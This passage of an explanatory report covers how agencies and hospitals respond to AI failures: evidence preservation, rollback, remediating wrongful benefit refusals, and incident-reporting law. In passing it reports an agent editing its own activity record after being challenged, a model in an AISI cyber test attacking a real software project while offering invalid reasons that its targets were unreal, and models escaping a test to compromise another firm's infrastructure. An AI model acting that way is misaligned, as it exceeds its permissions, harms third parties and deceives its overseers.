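The copies should include the ordinary decision log, the model's standing instructions and its exact raw output, which a rerun may not recreate. Some of this evidence is probably on the supplier's computers, and a supplier rushing to fix the model could overwrite the faulty version. The contract should require the supplier to keep that version until the investigation ends.

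An agent must also be unable to alter the records of what it did. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler stresses the importance of independent records in its discussion of an incident in which an agent edited its own public activity after someone challenged it. If Ruth's agent can edit its own case notes, investigators need a second log that it cannot change. Nelson and colleagues also recommend that responders record their own actions, so that investigators can later distinguish the effects of the fault from those of the repair.

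### Keeping the service running

Once refusals are on hold and the old model is back in use, officers have to review about 800 proposed refusals a day. At six minutes each, this takes 80 hours a day, which requires at least 14 officers with six free hours each. The agency has nine reviewers. It could borrow staff, but many claimants will have to wait for the first few days.

The agency could pay these people provisionally. By the earlier figures, a mistaken refusal costs $5,000 and a mistaken payment $400, so paying everyone is cheaper than refusing everyone if more than 7.4 percent of refusals are wrong (400 ÷ 5,400). If 2 percent are wrong in normal times, refusing is cheaper then. During the fault, about 15 percent are wrong, so the agency should pay first and check afterwards. It can stop once a sample shows that the old model has brought the error rate back down.

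Meanwhile, the software can continue to approve clear claims if a quick check of a sample shows that the update did not damage approvals too. A partial fallback matters because a full one may be impossible. If deciding a claim from scratch takes half an hour, 8,000 claims a day require 4,000 hours of work, or about 667 officers. An agency that cut its staff after automating cannot hire and train that many people in a week.

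The officers who remain may also be out of practice, although the colonoscopy studies differ on how much skill people lose. Officers who have only confirmed the software's proposals may never have learned to build a case from payslips. The agency could maintain this skill by always deciding 1 percent of claims by hand. This would take 40 hours of work a day, or seven officers, who could train others in an emergency.

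CoSAI recommends quarterly exercises in which staff talk through an invented incident, along with hands-on drills. The discussions need few resources and help staff work out who would phone whom. But staff have to work manually for a day to discover problems such as half the officers having lost access to the payroll database.

### What shutdown and roll-back cannot undo

Roll-back restores an earlier version of the software, but it doesn't reverse anything the software has already done. Suppose an agent handled Ruth's claim from start to finish:

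| What the agent did | What staff can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refused her claim | Reopen it and pay the arrears | Two weeks without income |
| Stopped her housing supplement | Restart it and write to her landlord | The loss of her flat |
| Began to recover her advance | Cancel the debt and refund any deductions | Bank charges for missed payments |
| Emailed her employer about undeclared work | Send a correction | The employer's suspicion |

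Restoring the agency's records from a nine-day-old backup would not help either. It would erase about 71,000 sound decisions along with the bad ones, and Ruth's employer would still have the email. Nelson and colleagues ask responders to weigh restoring only the affected files against restoring everything.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause new errors. If the agent has stopped Ruth's supplement but not yet recorded why, an officer who opens the file will find a missing payment and no explanation. A stop control should therefore produce a list of unfinished tasks, and someone has to complete or reverse each one.

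The supplier may have retired the old version, or that version may now give wrong results because the benefit rules have changed since the agency last used it. An agency can require the supplier to keep the previous version running for, say, 90 days after each update. It also has to test the old version on current claims before relying on it.

Shutdown is least effective where the harm is physical. Suppose the service renews 2,000 prescriptions a month, and an update makes Daniel's chatbot stop asking about painkillers for nine days. Switching it off protects the next patient, but about 600 people already have their tablets. A doctor has to phone them, which takes 100 hours at ten minutes a call, and should start with those on blood thinners. Patients who were about to use the chatbot also need another way to renew their prescriptions, or the shutdown will cause a second incident.

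### Finding everyone affected

Nelson and colleagues describe the size of an incident as one of the hardest things to determine. They warn that a superficial search can leave the incident running elsewhere unnoticed. Ruth's agency can use three methods, each of which covers some of the weaknesses of the others.

The daily totals give a first estimate of 1,080 extra refusals. Chance alone could change this estimate by about 170 in either direction, and a factory closure in the same fortnight could change it further. The totals also don't show which refusals were wrong.

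A random sample gives a better estimate. The software refused 8,280 people in the nine days. Suppose experienced caseworkers decide 400 of those claims again and find 60 wrong refusals, 52 over holiday pay and eight for unrelated reasons. The 52 holiday pay errors are 13 percent of the sample, which suggests that the software wrongly refused about 1,076 people over holiday pay, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 830 to 1,380. This agrees with the first estimate. The other eight errors suggest that around 166 more people lost their benefit for reasons unrelated to the update, and the agency owes them money too.

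But a sample identifies only the people in it. To find the rest, data staff can search for every refused claim with a payment after the person's last day of work. Suppose this produces 1,170 names, about 90 of whom the agency was right to refuse for other reasons. The search might miss people whose employers described holiday pay in an unusual way, so caseworkers could then check 300 of the remaining 7,110 refusals. If they find no holiday pay errors, the error rate among the 7,110 is probably below 1 percent, which could still mean up to 71 people.

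The old model may also have made the same mistake, though less often, before the nine days the agency knows about, so the search should go back at least several months. It should include people who withdrew their claims after the software queried their holiday pay, because they won't appear in a list of refusals.

### Putting the decisions right

The agency should reverse the refusals itself, because it made the mistake and has the list of people affected. If it waited for people to appeal, most wouldn't. At the 18 percent appeal rate for American nursing facility denials, 194 of the 1,080 people would appeal and 886 would go without money they were owed.

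The agency could check all 1,170 files first. At half an hour each, this would take 585 hours, or about five days for 20 officers. Or it could pay everyone on the list immediately and check afterwards. Nobody would wait another week, but about 90 payments would be mistaken, which would cost $36,000 by the earlier figures. Paying first seems clearly better here, provided the agency promises not to recover the mistaken payments. Otherwise it would create new debts for people who did nothing wrong.

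Officers then have to reverse everything that followed from each refusal, such as the stopped supplement, the debt case and any fraud flag that other agencies have copied. If an agency corrects only the benefit decision, the same flag could trigger another refusal in six months.

The agency should also send each person a notice that admits the error, explains what it has changed, says when the money will arrive and names a person to contact. Some people will have lost their homes and won't receive a letter sent to their old address, so the agency should also phone, text and ask welfare charities to help. It should write to the other 7,110 people it refused in those nine days and offer each a new review, because the search may have missed some people affected by the error.

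Automatic correction doesn't replace the right to appeal to a person. Ruth may think the agency miscalculated her arrears, or someone the search left out may want to prove that a payment was holiday pay. The appeal should go to an officer who had no part in the original decision, can see the full record and can change the outcome. Debt recovery should stop until that officer decides.

Arrears replace the money Ruth missed but don't cover her bank charges or the loss of her flat. She could sue, but Reed and colleagues explain that legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and what precautions the user took. The agency could say it had no reason to expect its supplier's update to misread holiday pay, and the supplier could say it never knew how the agency would use the model. Gardhouse and colleagues call such fragmented responsibility the "many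 hands problem".

A compensation scheme would spare Ruth that argument. The agency could pay everyone a small fixed sum for the delay, without asking for proof, and assess larger losses individually. The fixed sum should be small because a large one makes mistaken payments expensive, as reports on the Dutch childcare scheme suggest. The agency should pay first and settle with the supplier later.

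### Investigating, and the AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to respond when a model in one of its cybersecurity tests acted without authorisation against a real software project outside the institute. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the response.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They declared an incident, stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. This was fast, though no claimants depended on the tests. The behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the test could have caught it sooner.

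Staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, using automated scanning and expert readers, and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. AISI also widened the search to old test transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Ruth's agency would do the same by looking for holiday pay errors from before the update.

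AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. It had already told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users involved. It also contacted other affected parties and planned an outside review by METR, an independent evaluator. The account includes AISI's mistakes, such as being too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, which made it easier to be open. A benefits agency that had caused people to lose their homes would face much stronger pressure to say little.

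Finding out why the model behaved this way took longer. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reported experiments that recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it had said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So if Ruth's agency asks its software whether holiday pay counts as wages, a right answer is little evidence that the software applies the rule. Investigators should instead run hundreds of test claims through both versions and compare the results.

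They should also ask why the agency installed the update without testing it on holiday pay, and why the alarm was set so high. CoSAI recommends reviewing an incident within one to two weeks of resolving it, and focusing on weaknesses in the system rather than on blame. NHS England takes a similar approach in its Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, published in 2022 to replace an older process built around a separate category of "serious incidents". Hospitals now choose how deeply to examine most incidents based on what they could learn, although some, such as certain deaths linked to problems in care, still require a full investigation. Hospitals are also expected to involve patients, families and staff.

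Under this approach, a pharmacist's discovery that the chatbot never asked Daniel about ibuprofen might deserve closer investigation than an injury whose cause everyone already understands. The framework keeps learning separate from decisions about blame and liability, which should make staff more willing to talk. But Ruth might reasonably want to know who ignored the first complaints. The agency can answer her through a separate process, as long as it does not use the review as a reason to withhold the facts.

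### Returning to service

AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a reassessment of test design. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. AISI had committed to the conditions publicly while the tests were still paused, which made it harder to relax them later.

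Ruth's agency could set its own conditions in the same way. The supplier's corrected model would first have to process 300 valid claims with late holiday pay and refuse none of them. That result would show with 95 percent confidence that the model wrongly refuses fewer than about 1 percent of such claims. The test should also include claims with bonuses, redundancy pay and other late payments, in case the correction has only shifted the errors to those claims.

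Next, the corrected model could run alongside the old one for two weeks without affecting anyone, while caseworkers examine every claim on which the two disagree. After that, the corrected model could propose refusals for officers to approve. CoSAI recommends a phased return like this, with closer monitoring and approval from leaders at key stages. Nelson and colleagues recommend that the organisation declare the incident over only when it has met the criteria for closure, and that it write a report on what happened and what it learned.

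The senior official who restores automatic refusals should not be the incident lead, who may be eager to finish, or anyone from the supplier. That official should also check how many of the 1,170 cases are still open, and should keep automatic refusals off if the officers who would catch the next fault are still busy repairing the last one.

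## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

A company whose medical device seriously harms a patient generally has to tell a regulator within 30 days, and sooner in Europe. No comparable duty yet covers software that wrongly stops someone's benefits. The EU AI Act will create one, but it probably won't bind any provider before December 2027. Even then, under the European Commission's draft guidance, most individual mistakes would go unreported.

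### What the EU AI Act counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets serious harm to health in this definition to include a life-threatening illness, a hospital stay, and a psychological illness that keeps someone from significant life activities. Indirect harm of this kind must also be reported if it probably would not have happened without the system's error, even when a person made the final decision. For example, an AI system might misread a scan and lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. But the draft leaves out harm that results from users' own unexpected errors, so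 a provider might try to blame an officer who failed to notice Ruth's holiday pay.

The draft interprets the part on fundamental rights narrowly. It would make a breach reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights "on a large scale", because authorities could otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity and a credit scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region.

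*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for defining serious incidents more vaguely than the OECD does. For example, the OECD's definition requires a "serious" violation of rights, while the Act leaves that word out. The Commission's draft effectively puts it back.

With a threshold based on scale, someone has to know an error is widespread before they can tell that it must be reported. Ruth's agency made about 120 extra wrong refusals a day for nine days, and its staff learned of three of them from a welfare adviser's phone call. If they had treated those three as isolated mistakes, they would have seen nothing to report.

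### The deadlines in Article 73

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* makes the provider responsible for reporting to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident occurred.

| What happened | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
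| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. If someone has died, the provider has to report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The first report can be incomplete.

The reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The Commission's draft is inconsistent about whose awareness counts. Its summary of the deadlines mentions only the provider's, but its passage on critical infrastructure also mentions the deployer's. The difference would matter if an agency waited two weeks to tell its supplier.

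A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in at least three member states. Suppose the supplier had installed the same faulty model at benefits agencies in three member states. If the wrong refusals counted as a serious incident at all, the supplier might have two days to report them instead of 15.

Under Article 26, a deploying agency that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the agency takes on the provider's duties.

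After reporting, the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During its investigation, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause until it has told the authorities. The draft guidance mentions software updates and changes to log files. This restriction could discourage a quick repair, but the provider can send a short first notice and keep a copy of the faulty model before rolling back. The agency can hold back its refusal letters immediately, because doing so does not change the model.

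Some reports will go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) puts the Office in charge of most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, though not medical devices. Ruth's supplier would report to the AI Office if it had built its software on its own general-purpose model, but to the national authority if it had licensed the model from another company.

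### Does Article 73 already apply?

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it appears to bind nobody yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that make a system high-risk don't start until December 2027 or August 2028. The July regulation that postponed those rules also postponed the main duties of providers and deployers, but it didn't change the start date of Article 73.

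The amended Article 111 seems to give Ruth's software a grace period, even if the software is already on the Act's list of sensitive uses regardless of when the classification rules begin. The grace period covers every system in use today, unless its design changes significantly after the new dates.

No court or regulator appears to have confirmed this reading, though the law firm Pinsent Masons also listed incident reporting among the delayed rules. The position is clearer for deployers, because lawmakers expressly postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 26.

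The guidance isn't final either. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission only published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that summer that the Commission had not published one, and none appears to have followed. The draft also has gaps, such as an ellipsis in brackets where it should give an example of a reportable incident with a medical device.

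Separate reporting rules already cover the most powerful general-purpose models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI notified the AI Office after its models escaped a test in July and compromised part of another company's infrastructure.

### Reporting harm from medical devices

For AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one, the EU AI Act limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries and deaths come under device law, which has required reports for decades:

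| | EU | Great Britain | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer reports a death | 10 days | 10 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| Manufacturer reports other serious harm | 15 days, or 10 if the harm was unanticipated | 15 days, or 10 if the harm was unanticipated | 30 days | 10 days |
| Urgent danger to others | 2 days | 2 days | 5 working days | No separate limit |
| Faults that could have caused serious harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
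| Hospitals must report | Depends on the country | No general device-law duty | Yes, within 10 working days | Yes, within 30 days |

Device law covers some near misses, unlike Article 73. In the EU, a serious incident includes one that "might have led" to death or serious harm. The FDA requires reports of malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. American hospitals report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. Doctors' offices are exempt from this reporting.

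In the UK, clinicians and patients can report a suspected problem with a medicine or device through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. Manufacturers have a separate legal duty to report.

Device law works better for a broken pump than for an AI system that is expected to make some errors. The eye screening software IDx-DR missed about 13 percent of patients with more than mild disease in its main trial. If it misses one more patient, the manufacturer could reasonably say that it performed as described. The EU's rules for laboratory tests explicitly exempt manufacturers from reporting individual wrong results that they expected and documented, as long as they monitor the trend. But if a software update raised the miss rate from 13 to 26 percent, no single patient's file would show the change. Someone would have to compare the software's results with later diagnoses across many patients.

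### What hospitals and government agencies disclose

NHS England runs a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events, where staff can record incidents at every level of harm, including near misses, without having to prove that the software was at fault. This makes it a better place than the Yellow Card scheme to record a confusing event, but an entry there doesn't replace a Yellow Card report. NHS organisations must also tell patients about incidents that caused significant harm.

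US federal agencies have to publish inventories of how they use AI and, under OMB's memorandum, summaries of the reasons for any waivers. The memorandum doesn't require them to publish individual errors. By contrast, federal law requires an agency to notify Congress within seven days about a major cybersecurity incident, such as the theft of a million benefit records. An agency has no equivalent deadline for reporting that an AI system refused thousands of valid benefit claims.

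Privacy law in the EU and UK has a similar gap. An organisation has 72 hours to report many personal data breaches, but these are security failures, such as a leak or an accidental deletion. A wrong decision based on correctly stored data usually isn't a breach.

### A missed cancer, a stopped benefit and a near miss

Suppose skin lesion software classifies Helen's mole as benign, and eight months later a dermatologist at another hospital finds a melanoma. Device law may require a report, since the delay could seriously harm her, but first the dermatologist has to find out that software made the earlier assessment, and the manufacturer has to treat the miss as a possible malfunction rather than an expected error. Article 73 wouldn't cover the case, because no one has breached Helen's fundamental rights.

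Two of the Commission's examples of indirect harm are therefore rather odd. Both involve AI that misleads a doctor about a patient. Such a system would often be a medical device, so Article 73 wouldn't require a report of the injury.

Ruth's refusal on its own would go unreported everywhere. The 1,080 refusals together might count as a large-scale breach in the EU once the rules apply. However, the Commission's examples all concern discrimination, and misreading holiday pay affects people whatever their origin or sex. Benefit rules are also largely national, so a provider could argue that it had broken no EU obligation. The duty to report would be clearer if someone became seriously ill or died after losing their income. Families told the Robodebt inquiry about suicides after debt notices, and the draft appears to cover this kind of indirect harm, although the Act would probably not cover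 Robodebt itself because it used simple arithmetic.

In the third case, Daniel's pharmacist asks about painkillers, learns of the ibuprofen and sends him back to a doctor. Nobody is hurt, so Article 73 doesn't apply. If the chatbot is a medical device, its manufacturer may have to report a fault that could have led to a stroke, but only if the pharmacist tells someone. In Utah, Doctronic's monthly reports to the state cover complaints and known harm, so they may not include this incident.

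| Case | EU | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen's missed cancer | Device report, if the manufacturer learns of it and suspects a malfunction | Same, plus an optional Yellow Card | Device report; a hospital may also have to report |
| Ruth's refusal | None | None | None |
| All 1,080 refusals | Possibly, once the AI Act's rules apply | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Daniel's near miss | Device report, if the chatbot is a device and the error could have seriously harmed him | Pharmacist can record it and send a Yellow Card | Device report only if the FDA treats the chatbot as a device |

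Reporting rules are weakest for benefits, where a wrong decision can make someone lose their home without injuring them. The rules for healthcare are much broader, but they depend on people recognising that software contributed to an incident.

### What American device reports show

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. Sixteen percent described harm, 4 percent described near misses, and two thirds described hazards that could have caused harm.

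Problems with the data entered into the device contributed to 82 percent of the events. Only 7 percent involved problems with how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the device itself. Investigators who looked only at the algorithm would therefore miss many problems, such as poor images or a clinician misunderstanding the result.

Many reports contain too little detail to establish whether AI played any part. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged 108 to be potentially related to the AI, and could not tell for another 148. AI-enabled devices can also have faults unrelated to the AI, such as a broken cable, so the number of reports about them does not measure how often the AI failed.

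*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports in the FDA's MAUDE database for AI devices that the agency cleared between 2010 and 2023. A few products accounted for the great majority. The other devices may have been safe, rarely used or wrong in ways that nobody noticed, and the database doesn't show which.

The database also doesn't record how often people use each device. If one product has 20 reports from a million scans and another has five from 10,000, a hospital that compared only the totals would choose the second, even though its reporting rate is 25 times as high.

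### How much goes unreported?

Nobody has measured what share of clinical AI errors reach a regulator, but evidence about devices and hospital care generally suggests the share could be small. In 1986, the US Government Accountability Office found that hospitals reported less than 1 percent of device problems to the FDA, though the law did not yet require them to report. In 2025, the US health department's inspector general found that hospitals had failed to record about half of the harm that Medicare patients in its sample suffered during their stays. A hospital is unlikely to report an event to anyone else if its own system hasn't recorded it.

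Manufacturers also miss deadlines. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined more than four million reports from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers filed 71 percent within the required 30 days and about 9 percent after more than six months. Many of the rest had missing or invalid dates. These figures cover all kinds of devices, but there is no obvious reason to expect makers of AI to report more promptly.

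People who gave evidence to the UK's National Commission raised similar concerns about under-reporting, inconsistent reports and low awareness of the Yellow Card scheme, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that many clinicians don't know the scheme already covers AI devices, and that there is wide support for a central reporting system. Better publicity might raise awareness, but it wouldn't help a doctor like Helen's dermatologist, who knows about Yellow Cards but doesn't know that an AI system assessed her mole.

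### What the National Commission proposed

According to HTN, the Commission's final recommendations include more regular performance reports on AI devices and a way for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks. These could partly solve the problem of expected errors, because a manufacturer could report a rise in a device's miss rate without first identifying an injured patient.

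The Commission also wants a better Yellow Card scheme, more information sharing, and clearer communication about safety concerns to patients and professionals. Its proposed public source of safety information would let people look up individual AI devices. To be useful, this source should show how many patients each device has assessed alongside the number of reports about it. It should also give the software version, since a fault in last year's version may not affect the current one.

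All of these recommendations concern healthcare, so even a full set of new rules based on them wouldn't cover Ruth.

### What voluntary databases can count

Public databases collect some of the incidents that no law requires anyone to report. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group press articles and other accounts of the same event into one incident. It contains well over a thousand incidents and is useful for finding earlier examples of a failure. For example, an agency planning to automate fraud findings could read there about MiDAS.

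The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor automatically searches news articles to find incidents and hazards. It can show which kinds of failure the press is covering and when coverage rises. A rise could mean AI is causing more harm, more people are using it, or journalists have become more interested in it.

In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework, which is a standard set of questions. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover matters such as what happened, how severe the harm was and which system was involved. If countries use the same questions, they can combine their reports and spot a fault that crosses borders. The European Commission says it will align reporting under the AI Act with the OECD's work where possible.

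A common form can't capture incidents that nobody submits. Ruth's refusal would probably not enter either collection unless a journalist wrote about it, and Daniel's near miss almost certainly wouldn't. Neither collection records how many correct decisions the same systems made, so neither can give an error rate. They are more useful for showing that a type of failure is possible than for showing how common it is.

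### Should reporting be mandatory or confidential?

The case for a legal duty to report is that companies have good reasons to stay quiet. A supplier that admits its model misreads holiday pay could lose customers and face lawsuits, while a less honest competitor would look safer. Regulators also need the supplier's name to order a repair. Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office can fine the providers it supervises for breaking any of the Act's rules that apply to them, including the duty to report. National laws set the penalties for other providers.

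A fine for failing to report an incident deters companies only if the regulator has some chance of discovering the incident. Companies may also file many vague reports to protect themselves. A reporting duty works best for events that are hard to hide and easy to define, such as a death.

Near-miss reports are harder to obtain by threatening people, because those who know about near misses are often officers, nurses or pharmacists who fear blame. Aviation has long used confidential reporting for this reason. In the United States, NASA has run a system since 1976 that takes reports from pilots and others and removes their names. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

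Denmark offers some evidence that such protection matters. In 2001 it changed its law to protect aviation staff who reported their mistakes from punishment and publicity. Nørbjerg (2003), in *The creation of an aviation safety reporting culture in Danish air traffic control*, reports that air traffic controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made it an offence not to report, so the rise can't be credited to confidentiality alone. Protecting people who report honest mistakes and punishing those who fail to report is probably a better model for AI than either fines or immunity alone.

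Confidentiality can disadvantage the people harmed. An anonymous note that software misread a claim may help the next claimant, but it won't restore Ruth's money or tell her what happened. An agency could also use a blame-free process to keep embarrassing failures private. Airlines can't do this after a crash, because they must report it and investigators normally publish their findings.

Public services could use the same division. Providers and agencies would have to report serious harm, including large-scale wrongful refusals, and would face fines if they hid it. Staff would send near misses to a separate body with no power to discipline them. That body could remove the staff member's name but keep the software's name and version so that other agencies can check for the same fault.
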